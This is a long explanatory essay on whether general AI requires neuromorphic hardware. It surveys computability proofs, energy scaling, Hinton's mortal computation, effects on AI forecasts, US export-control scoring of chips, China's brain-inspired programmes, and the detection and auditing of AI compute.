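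Avoiding weight fetches saves much less energy in training than in inference. A training run processes millions of tokens between updates, so a GPU can use each weight it fetches for many tokens without making users wait. If it applies an 8-bit weight to 4,000 tokens, fetching that weight adds 0.007 pJ per token, about 3% of the energy of the multiply-accumulate operation itself. To gain an advantage in training, a neuromorphic chip would need arithmetic or communication between chips that uses less energy, or a learning method that requires less of both. It would also need room for the intermediate results that backpropagation uses, and weights that it can change accurately millions of times.

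IBM designed NorthPole only for inference, not training. DeBole and colleagues spent up to two weeks fine-tuning their 8-billion-weight model on eight H100 GPUs before it was accurate enough at low precision to run on NorthPole. To compete in training, a rival to GPUs would have to train a model with at least a few billion weights from scratch, match the accuracy of a GPU system, and use less total energy. It would then have to repeat the result with a larger model, because local learning rules have so far fallen further behind backpropagation as networks have grown.

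## Does general intelligence need brain-like hardware?

No one has found a feature of intelligence that requires brain-like hardware. Such hardware would be necessary only if general intelligence depended on some feature of the brain that conventional chips could not reproduce at a usable speed and cost. Mathematical results almost completely rule out the possibility that brain-like hardware can compute things conventional chips cannot. They do less to rule out a large advantage in speed or energy use, which could make general AI impractical on conventional chips even if it were possible in principle.

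### What an ordinary computer can imitate

A digital neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2 stores each neuron's state in a fixed number of bits and updates it by a fixed rule. An ordinary computer can store the same numbers and apply the same rule. At each time step, it goes through the neurons one by one, works out which fire, and schedules their spikes for delivery. The six-step table in the first section shows this process for one neuron. On some chips, messages arrive in a slightly different order from run to run, but a simulator can reproduce any order the chip could produce. So if a program on a neuromorphic chip were generally intelligent, the same program would give the same answers on a conventional chip, though perhaps much more slowly.

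Date, Schuman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* that neuromorphic and digital computers can compute exactly the same things. They compared neuromorphic computing with the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can compute whatever a digital computer can, given enough time and memory. Neuromorphic computing can't compute anything more, because programs such as the NEST simulator already reproduce spiking computations on ordinary computers. To show that it can compute as much, they built circuits from neurons with only a threshold and a leak, and synapses with only a weight and a delay. In one of the simplest, which adds 1 to a number x, one neuron passes on x, another passes on 1, and a third sends their sum. Chaining and repeating a few such circuits is enough to compute every function that a Turing machine can. The proof lets spikes carry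 whole numbers and assumes unlimited neurons, just as a Turing machine has unlimited memory.

Equivalence of this kind doesn't show that a simulation would be fast enough to use. On Carlsmith's estimates, described earlier, there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than about 220 megawatts of B200 GPUs running at their peak rate. Memory limits could raise that figure a great deal, but companies already build large data centres that use 220 megawatts. The efficiency of brain-like hardware would make it necessary only if nobody could afford to do the same work on conventional hardware.

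### Weights with infinitely many digits

Analog hardware is harder to imitate exactly because its voltages and conductances vary continuously. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks with a fixed number of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs a value between 0 and 1. They proved that such a network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can if every weight is a ratio of two whole numbers, but that it can in principle solve some problems no Turing machine can if even one weight can be any real number.

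The extra power comes from the digits of that weight. A real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode an endless list of circuits, one for every possible input length. A network of about 1,000 units reads through the digits until it reaches the circuit for its input's length, then runs it. Because the circuits can encode answers that no program could work out, the network can give those answers. But they must already be encoded in the weight, and an engineer could not calculate the digits needed to set it.

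*Super-Turing Computation*, a UMass page from Siegelmann's laboratory, replies that nobody has to know the number. Any process that a real number affects might compute more than a Turing machine can, and brains might be an example, since their neurons all differ slightly. Siegelmann and Sontag also offered their networks as a possible answer to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that ordinary computation can't account for human intelligence.

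Their proofs show how much precision this would take. A computation of T steps uses only a number of bits proportional to T from each weight, so a digital machine that had those bits could reproduce any run of limited length. For a weight's later digits to affect a 1,000-step computation, a device would have to hold the weight to something like 1,000 bits, or one part in 10³⁰¹. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, reach roughly one part in 10¹⁸, or 60 bits. The memristor described earlier has 5 bits. Siegelmann and Sontag conceded that their work might be irrelevant to human cognition, because researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices.

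Noise is an even more serious objection. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that any reasonable kind of analog noise, however weak, reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of distinguishable states. Noise blurs neighbouring states together, so only a limited number remain reliably distinct and the network can't use infinitely many digits. The result also covers networks of spiking neurons, even with unlimited time and weights of any real value. Every real computer is a finite automaton too, because its memory is limited.

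Gaussian (bell-curve) noise is worse still. Maass and Sontag showed that an analog network with this noise can't even recognise whether a string of arbitrary length began with a 0. The network has to store the first symbol while the rest arrive, and at every step noise has a small chance of destroying it. If a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, it is right 91% of the time after 100,000 steps but only 57% after a million, little better than a guess. Digital circuits make such flips extremely rare by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1.

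The brain is a noisy analog system, so whatever makes it intelligent has to work despite its noise. A digital simulation therefore doesn't need to track voltages more finely than the noise allows, and it can add random numbers if the noise is useful. This means that analog hardware has no known computing power that a brain could use and a digital machine couldn't match, though it doesn't prove that anyone knows which details to simulate.

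### Fewer neurons and fewer spikes

Even if two machines can compute the same things, one may need far fewer parts, fewer steps or less energy. Complexity theory studies how these requirements grow with the size of a problem, and spiking networks have some provable advantages in this respect.

*Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) describes a biologically relevant function that one spiking neuron can compute but that takes hundreds of hidden units in an ordinary network with smooth, S-shaped outputs. Coincidence detection shows how timing can reduce the number of neurons needed. The task is to tell whether two lists of bits, arriving as simultaneous spikes, both have a 1 in the same position. Delaying both inputs at position 1 by one millisecond, both at position 2 by two, and so on, makes spikes from the same position reach the neuron together and spikes from different positions arrive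 at different times. If each spike's effect lasts less than a millisecond and the neuron needs two spikes to reach its threshold, it fires only when there is a match.

Maass was comparing types of neural network, though, and an ordinary computer doesn't have to use a neural network for this task. A 64-bit processor can compare lists of 1,000 bits with 16 instructions. Delays may still be useful for learning. Maass cites a result that the variety of functions a neuron can learn grows faster with the number of adjustable delays than with the number of adjustable weights. A program on a GPU can learn delays too, by storing them as numbers.

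Some evidence also suggests that the brain relies on the timing of spikes. People can recognise a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds, although the signal passes through at least ten stages of neurons. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so each stage has time for about one spike per neuron, too few to measure a firing rate. Maass concluded that firing rates are a doubtful code for fast thinking. If he is right, the rate-coded networks in earlier sections are a poor model of the brain, but a model based on spike timing would still be an algorithm.

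*On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (Kwisthout and Donselaar, 2020) added energy use to the theory by counting spikes. In its framework, an ordinary computer builds a spiking network for a given input, and the network then decides the answer. The network is limited in its number of time steps, its size, and its total number of spikes. The work of building the network must also be counted, because otherwise the ordinary computer could solve the problem in advance and build a one-neuron network that gives the right answer.

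They proved that if both steps must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the combination solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The builder has time to construct only a network of polynomial size, and an ordinary computer can simulate a network of that size step by step. Spiking networks, they write, are "no magical devices". They still expect the networks to use less energy, but nobody had yet shown whether allowing more spikes always lets a network solve more problems, as allowing more time does for ordinary computers.

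Aimone (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms*, explains more clearly when energy use can differ. He finds no general advantage in time or space over other highly parallel machines. But a conventional computer's energy use depends on the work scheduled, while an ideal neuromorphic machine's depends on the activity that occurs. Take a solver with a million connections that runs for 1,000 steps. If every connection is active at every step, it handles a billion events. If activity falls by 1% at each step as the solver approaches its answer, it handles only 100 million. Running longer hardly raises that total, so over 10,000 steps the saving is a hundredfold compared with full activity.

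Dense networks gain nothing from this, because most of their connections stay active. Conventional computers can also keep a list of the active parts and skip the rest, though Aimone notes that managing the list adds work. So under this theory, neuromorphic hardware may have an energy advantage that grows with problem size, but only when activity is sparse and fading. The brain's low firing rates suggest general intelligence can run on sparse activity, but the spiking language models built so far fire much more often than the brain does.

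In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, Aimone (2017) contrasted neural hardware with quantum computing, which promises exponential speed-ups on a few tasks such as factoring large numbers. He expected neural hardware to offer smaller trade-offs between energy, space and time, and looked to new algorithms from neuroscience for lasting progress.

### The advocates' case

The best-known attempt to link neuromorphic hardware to general AI came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (Pei, Deng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) argued that computer science and neuroscience were pursuing general AI on incompatible machines, the first with ordinary neural networks and the second with spiking ones. The team's Tianjic chip could run both. It had 156 cores, with about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses in total,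 and each core could handle ordinary numbers, spikes or a mixture.

In a demonstration, the Tianjic chip controlled a bicycle that rode by itself. An ordinary convolutional network detected a person in the camera's view, and a model from neuroscience tracked that person's position. A spiking network recognised spoken commands, another ordinary network kept the bicycle upright, and another network chose what to do next. All of them ran on one chip at the same time, so Tianjic could combine very different networks in a moving machine.

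The bicycle is much weaker evidence about general AI, because its designers prepared a separate network for each narrow skill, and it couldn't take on an unfamiliar task. The two traditions were also less separate than the paper suggests, since GPUs can run both kinds of network and researchers already use them to train spiking ones. Pei, Deng and colleagues hoped that a shared platform would stimulate research, which is a version of the enabling claim. They did not argue that general AI would be impossible without such a chip.

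Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Brains and Machines* that predicting the next word gives language models only a shallow grasp of the world, and that these models understand little about causes and have no body. They contrast this with the brain, which learns from few examples, adapts as it goes, and combines its senses. They want AI with adjustable synapses, sparse spikes, layered memory and a link between language and movement, and they expect neuromorphic chips to supply the hardware. Their survey began largely as a project by students and mentors in a neuroscience course at the University of Georgia.

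One of their examples is a robot with organic electronic circuits that learned to avoid a hot cup. It sensed the cup's appearance and heat, and its circuits strengthened the link between the two signals until the sight alone made it pull back. They present this as learning about cause and effect. The robot does demonstrate learning inside a device, but a small program on an ordinary microcontroller could associate the same signals and record which came first.

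Shankar and colleagues are candid about the gaps. They call language models the closest approximation to general AI so far, say it may be too early to tell what is missing, and list the full integration of spikes into large models as unsolved. Most of what they want to copy is also a matter of software:

| Feature of the brain | Can a conventional chip run it? | What special hardware could change |
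|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity | yes, though it may save little work | energy |
| Learning rules that use only local signals | yes | energy, and learning on small devices |
| Spike timing and delays | yes, with times stored as numbers | speed and energy |
| Short-term and long-term memory stores | yes | speed and energy |
| Memory beside computation | it can produce the same results without it | speed and energy |
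| The quirks of one analog device | only approximately | energy, but copying becomes harder |

Neuroscience could therefore turn out to be essential to general AI while neuromorphic chips did not.

Some sceptics have also made weak arguments. The industry analyst Rob Enderle wrote in *Why Neuromorphic Computing Isn't on the Critical Path to General AI* (2021) that people don't understand the brain well enough to copy it and that deep learning was more promising. Deep learning's progress since then fits his forecast. But our poor understanding of the brain is a reason to expect slow progress in copying it, and has little bearing on whether a spiking chip could run a successful algorithm that isn't copied from the brain.

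### Knowledge that dies with the chip

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for brain-like hardware and, later, against it. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he points out that digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any copy of a chip and can be kept after every copy has failed. This requires circuits precise enough to behave identically, and those circuits use a lot of power.

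Hinton proposed using analog chips that could be cheap and irregular, and that would learn to use their own irregularities, much as a brain does. The weights learned on one chip would be useless on any other, so they would be lost when that chip failed. He calls this mortal computation, and suggests that it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

Backpropagation requires an accurate model of the computation it is correcting, which nobody has for an irregular chip, so such a chip needs another way to learn. In Hinton's alternative, each layer receives real data and false data in turn and adjusts its weights to be more active for the real data. This requires no model of the other layers. In his tests, the method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well on several small problems.

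The drawback is that mortal chips can't pool what they learn. One chip can pass on what it has learned only by having another imitate its outputs. A thousand identical digital copies, by contrast, can each train on different text and average the changes to their weights, so that every copy benefits from all the text. In a 2023 talk, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton argued that this ability may make digital intelligence superior despite its greater energy use.

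A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights contains 64 billion bits, which a 100-gigabit network link can copy in under a second. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, conveying 64 billion bits would take 52 years. The comparison is crude, because weights contain a lot of redundancy and chips could exchange examples much faster than people talk, but the gap is enormous.

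A chip learning on its own is just as slow. At 100 tokens a second, it would need about 4,750 years to read Llama-3's 15 trillion training tokens. If it could learn from as few words as a person does, it would need only about 23 days. Mortal computation is therefore a plausible path to general AI only with a learning method about as data-efficient as a person's, which no one has found. Digital machines could probably use such a method too, and would still be able to share what they learned.

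Digital neuromorphic chips avoid the problem because their weights can be copied exactly, but they give up the extra savings Hinton hoped for. The noise-tolerant training described in the section on analog memory is a compromise that lets one set of weights work tolerably on many imperfect chips.

### What AI has done without it

The claim that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware must also account for what conventional hardware has already achieved. Shankar and colleagues say that language models perform at a human level on many different tasks. They also describe BrainGPT, an ordinary language model that other researchers fine-tuned on neuroscience papers. On the BrainBench test, it predicted the results of new neuroscience experiments more accurately than human experts in the field.

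Predicting results is only one part of research, and none of this shows that conventional chips are enough for general AI, which has to do nearly all intellectual work reliably. It does count against the argument that brain-like hardware is necessary because expert judgement about new research requires spikes, analog circuits or a body. Advocates who still think such hardware is necessary now have to say which remaining ability conventional hardware can't support.

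### Are the remaining weaknesses due to hardware?

Visual perception is one ability that might require brain-like hardware. If a model misreads a picture that a child would understand at once, its chip may seem to be at fault, because the child's visual system is brain-like hardware.

But the same network would give the same answers on a neuromorphic chip, apart from small rounding differences, or worse ones if the chip were noisy. Hardware can cause such a weakness only indirectly, by making a better network too expensive to train or run. If that were the problem, a larger network or more computing per answer should help, and if the errors remained, the network's design or training would be the likelier cause. Spikes are not an obvious remedy either, since the spiking networks described earlier were, if anything, slightly less accurate at recognising images.

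Robot control is harder to judge because a real robot also has limits on weight, power and time. A simulated robot gives a cleaner test because it has no battery and the simulation can pause until the controller responds. If a model still fails there, the chip's speed and power use can't be the reason. Spiking systems have not solved robot control either. Shankar and colleagues report that spiking controllers manage simple movements and spiking language models handle text, but that no system yet combines the two in a common spiking format.

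Advocates of neuromorphic computing most often mention current AI's difficulty learning continually from experience, but the Loihi 2 experiment described earlier suggests that continual learning depends on the algorithm rather than the chip.

### Bodies and deadlines

Architecture could matter most for a machine that has to act in the physical world. A robot that stumbles has a fraction of a second to recover, so simulating the right controller too slowly would not prevent a fall. Speed matters less in work such as mathematics, where a person can wait an hour for a proof.

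Indiveri and Sandamirskaya base their case for neuromorphic hardware on this kind of agent. They want time and space in the circuit to represent time and space in the world. A fading voltage can track how long ago something happened. Neighbouring neurons can represent neighbouring positions, and a patch of active neurons can keep track of a target even when the robot briefly loses sight of it. In their approach, called dynamic neural fields, these patches persist and compete, and the winning pattern determines what the robot does. A GPU can simulate all of this, but it has to repeatedly calculate changes that happen physically in the analog circuit.

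This is a good argument for efficient controllers, with some support from the drone and robot results in earlier sections, but a weaker one about general intelligence. Human thought is slow, taking a tenth of a second to recognise a picture and much longer to make a plan. A robot can leave fast reflexes to a small onboard controller and send harder questions to a data centre, which adds a delay of tens of milliseconds over a good network.

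A robot can't rely on remote computers where there is no network, as in a mine, on another planet or in a disaster zone, so it has to carry all its computing hardware. A computer that draws 1 kilowatt would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours, even if the motors used nothing, while a 20-watt computer could run for four days. If conventional chips never closed that gap, a generally intelligent robot that worked alone for days might need brain-like hardware, but a general AI in a data centre would not.

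Some researchers believe that general intelligence can develop only through a body that acts and feels the results. If they are right, the learning system would need a body, real or simulated, but not a particular kind of chip. The system could run in a data centre, controlling many robots and learning from all of them at once. This view would support neuromorphic hardware only if a neuromorphic robot could learn or do something that a robot with the best conventional chip could not, given the same body, training and power budget. No one has yet reported such a result.

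## What would efficient neuromorphic hardware change for AI forecasts and oversight?

Brain-like hardware could change how soon general AI arrives and how well governments can monitor its development, even if general AI doesn't need such hardware. No existing neuromorphic chip runs the most capable models on a tenth or a hundredth of the energy that GPUs use. If one did, its effect on forecasts would depend mostly on whether it could also train models and whether it cost less to buy.

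### Electricity in a forecast

The best-known forecast based on the brain uses estimates of the brain's computation but not its 20 watts. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One starting point was the computation a brain does while growing up. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another was all the computation that nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount:

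affordable computation = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In her central case, spending doubles about every 2 years, operations per dollar every 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency every 2 to 3. Together, these trends double effective compute about 1.3 times a year. A tenfold rise in operations per dollar is 3.3 doublings, so it would bring her dates forward by about 2.6 years. A hundredfold rise would bring them forward by about 5.1 years.

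A tenfold energy saving would change Cotra's forecast much less, because electricity is a small part of the price of an operation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) puts energy at 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If energy were 10% of the cost of computing, a tenfold saving would cut that cost by 9% and bring Cotra's dates forward by about five weeks. A hundredfold saving would bring them forward by only four more days. A neuromorphic chip would have to be much cheaper per operation, as well as more efficient, to change the forecast by years.

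Energy matters more if developers can't get enough electricity at any price. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the available power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and that chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. If training took a tenth of the energy, the power limit would rise to 2 × 10³⁰ and chip production would become the tighter limit. The largest possible run would therefore grow only 4.5-fold, which is about one year's growth at the recent rate. A hundredfold energy saving would not allow a larger run than that unless the new chips were also easier to make in large numbers.

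### Running more or training more

Both calculations assume that the saving applies to training. The neuromorphic savings measured on language models so far are in inference, and nobody has trained a large model on a neuromorphic chip. A saving in inference would mainly increase how much models are used. With a tenfold saving, a company with a fixed supply of power could answer ten times as many requests or run a model ten times as long on each one.

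Efficient neuromorphic hardware could also help training indirectly, by saving power on inference. Suppose a company spends half its power on inference and half on training. A tenfold saving in inference would free 45% of the total. If the company bought enough GPUs to use that power for training, its training power would rise 1.9-fold, equal to about five months of growth at the recent rate. Some training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones. If generating answers took 80% of the energy used in reinforcement learning, a tenfold saving there would cut that stage's total energy 3.6-fold.

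The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that faster progress in hardware is probably bad for safety. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists several reasons. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, lets developers succeed with less understanding, and gives small projects a better chance. It also leaves more spare computing power for an AI to use once someone has built it. An inference-only chip would mostly add to this spare computing power, because developers would still need GPUs to train a model but could then run many more copies.

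### Bostrom's "neuromorphic AI"

Bostrom uses "neuromorphic AI" to mean AI that borrows the brain's algorithms, whatever chip it runs on, so his warnings about it are separate from the question of neuromorphic hardware. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicts that attempts to emulate a whole brain would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. Researchers would have learned enough to copy some of the brain's methods, but not enough to reproduce a particular person.

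In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth compares the neuromorphic path with designing AI from scratch and with emulating a particular brain. He reports Bostrom's view that it is the least safe of the three. A neuromorphic system would be messier than a designed one, and so harder to align with chosen values. It also would not inherit a person's values, as an emulation might.

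Bostrom's argument would count against neuromorphic hardware only if the chips led researchers to copy the brain's methods without understanding them. The language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips came from ordinary machine learning, so it is not neuromorphic AI in his sense. A close copy of the brain's learning methods would be neuromorphic AI, even if it ran on a GPU.

### How US export rules measure a chip

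The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports, scores AI chips by their peak arithmetic. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines "total processing performance" (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the larger input. "Performance density" is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only circuits with non-planar transistors, the kind in most chips from the 16-nanometre generation onwards, count towards the area.

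The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

The scores below are calculated from makers' specifications and are not official classifications:

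| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Above a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | not needed | yes |
| IBM NorthPole | about 210 trillion | about 1,680 | 2.1 | no |
| Mythic M1076 (analog) | 25 trillion | 200 | does not apply | no |
| Intel Loihi 2 | up to 17 trillion | up to 140 | up to 4.5 | no |

Loihi 2's figure is Hala Point's rated speed divided by its 1,152 chips. The rules score each chip separately, so combining chips in one machine doesn't raise the score.

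Energy efficiency alone would not exempt a chip from these rules, because the formula has no term for power. A chip as fast as a B200 that drew 100 watts instead of 1,000 would still score 36,000. Sparsity is more likely to create a gap, because BIS uses the dense speed of any chip that can process both dense and sparse matrices. A chip with a TPP of 1,590 is below every threshold, whatever its performance density. If it could skip nine-tenths of a model's operations, it would do the work of a dense chip scoring 15,900, about the same as Nvidia's H100. This is an inference from the rule, and it depends on a capable model that is sparse enough, which developers have yet to show on such a chip.

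The rule's definitions are also unclear for analog and spiking chips. The rule applies to chips with at least one "digital processing unit", and its examples include neural processors and in-memory processors. Most analog AI chips contain some digital processing, but it is unclear how to count multiplications that happen in a grid of resistors, or what bit length to give a continuous voltage. If a chip only adds weights when spikes arrive, its maker could argue that the chip performs no multiply-accumulates. Regulators could address this by counting each addition as a multiply-accumulate with an input of 1.

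Memory limits have a similar gap. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) considers exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NorthPole's on-chip memory delivers about 13,000 gigabytes a second, but it wouldn't count towards this limit because it is static memory rather than DRAM.

The rules are stricter when a chip leaves the factory. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is in the strictest category unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for its score, or the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For the transistor exception, either the manufacturer must package the chip outside China or an approved company must package it. Standard on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48, and 30 billion transistors can hold at most 625 million such weights.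 A Chinese company ordering a larger neuromorphic chip from a foreign factory might therefore hit this limit even if the chip's TPP was low. It could avoid the limit by spreading a model over smaller chips, as neuromorphic systems already do.

An older control-list category may cover some neuromorphic machines regardless of their speed. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4*, part of the territory's control list, includes "neural computers" and their specially designed components, with no performance threshold. *Classification Details* shows that the US list has an entry with the same number and a nearly identical heading. The European Union defines a neural computer as hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2 seems to fit this definition because it learns on the chip, while NorthPole seems not to because its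 weights stay fixed while it runs.

Other measures would cover neither chip. BIS defines a supercomputer by its speed in 64-bit or 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Hala Point's neuron cores don't perform. The Hong Kong list's general measure of computer performance is zero for any processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

### China's brain-inspired programmes

China's interest in brain-inspired computing predates the broad US controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, so avoiding those controls can't have been its original purpose. Chinese efforts to link neuroscience and AI began in 1999 or earlier, according to Hannas and Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A national plan made brain science a priority in 2006, and a 2016 programme included brain-inspired computing. CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of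 China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* describes a goal, announced in 2017, of merging human and machine intelligence, partly by modelling the brain's pathways.

Avoiding export controls may have become a purpose of China's neuromorphic research since then. Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* reports that neuromorphic and light-based computing make up the largest share of China's research on new kinds of chips, and argues that this work falls outside current restrictions. This is a journalist's interpretation, not a statement of government policy. China's science ministry invited proposals for a 2026 project on high-performance brain-inspired chips and their core software, according to an announcement on NYU Shanghai's research site. The project's title suggests an interest in powerful domestic chips, but not the reason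 for it.

Chinese developers would have a motive to pursue neuromorphic hardware, since legal routes to American chips are narrow. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for their operations elsewhere. Neuromorphic designs can also use older manufacturing processes. Tsinghua's Tianjic, for example, used a 28-nanometre process, which Chinese factories can run themselves. But older processes use more energy per operation, which would cancel part of any energy saving.

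So far, China's large brain-inspired models have run on conventional chips. SpikingBrain's developers trained it on GPUs from MetaX instead of Nvidia. According to China Daily, the director of the institute that built it said the model "might inspire" future neuromorphic chips with lower power consumption.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes export controls as a way to widen the gap in computing power between the United States and China. It cites estimates that training one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. An efficient neuromorphic chip for inference would help Chinese companies serve more users, but they would still need conventional accelerators for training. A neuromorphic chip that could train frontier models would weaken the controls far more.

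### Finding a data centre by its power use

Large AI sites are hard to hide partly because they need so much electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the power of large data centres from permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. The following table gives the power needed for a 100-day training run on B200s, assuming that the chips reach 40% of their peak 8-bit speed and that the whole site uses twice their rated power. The last two columns apply hypothetical savings to the whole site:

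| Training operations | B200s | Tenfold saving | Hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1.3 MW | 130 kW | 13 kW |
| 10²⁶ | 13 MW | 1.3 MW | 130 kW |
| 10²⁷ | 130 MW | 13 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 10²⁸ | 1.3 GW | 130 MW | 13 MW |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A site can already exceed that threshold on 1.3 megawatts, so power use is a poor way to find models of that size even without neuromorphic chips. A site running 10²⁷ operations would be conspicuous with current chips, but with a tenfold cut in power use it could pass for an ordinary data centre.

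Frontier developers would probably use the energy saved to train larger models at the same sites, which would remain visible. The main change would be that a group secretly trying to match an older model would be harder to detect. It would still have to buy the chips. If each chip stored as few parameters as Loihi 2 does, a trillion-parameter model would need thousands of them, so sales records might be a better way to find the group than electricity use.

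Counting operations could also become harder. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that thresholds based on floating-point operations don't apply to neuromorphic systems. That may be literally true of systems that compute with spikes. But the paper's main example is NorthPole's energy advantage over an H100 serving one user, and NorthPole doesn't use spikes. It ran a model with 3 billion weights, which takes about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. The example shows a difference in energy use, which operation counts aren't meant to measure.

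Regulators could count each spike at a connection as an operation, but a sparse model would then have a lower count than an equally capable dense one. More efficient algorithms cause the same problem on GPUs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the AI Act already does. Proposals for monitoring built into chips have given neuromorphic designs little attention, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, doesn't cover these designs systematically.

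### Inspecting a chip that keeps learning

Kashif and colleagues also argue that neuromorphic systems are hard to audit because their weights keep changing during use. The weights do change in some systems, but many neuromorphic chips run with fixed weights. An auditor can copy the weights and states from a digital chip if the maker provides access, then test the copy on an ordinary computer. To replay an asynchronous chip's run exactly, the auditor would also need a record of when its messages arrived.

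Analog chips are harder to inspect than digital ones. Because of noise and drift, test results from one chip might not hold for other chips, or for the same chip months later. A model that works on only one chip, as in Hinton's mortal computation, would be harder to audit but also harder to steal.

For chips that learn during use, Kashif and colleagues propose publishing a weight-change ratio, the number of weights that changed in a given period divided by the total. A sudden rise could reveal tampering or unexpected learning. But a small ratio doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. In the Loihi 2 object-recognition experiment, storing one new example required setting 1,280 input weights. On a chip with room for 120 million weights, that is a ratio of about 0.001%, yet it could be enough to teach the chip to recognise a new object.

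They also suggest that regulators require makers to report energy per inference. These figures would help buyers compare chips, but a chip that recognises handwritten digits using very little energy is no more dangerous than one that uses a lot. To judge risk, regulators would still have to test what the system can do, and repeat the tests as it learns.
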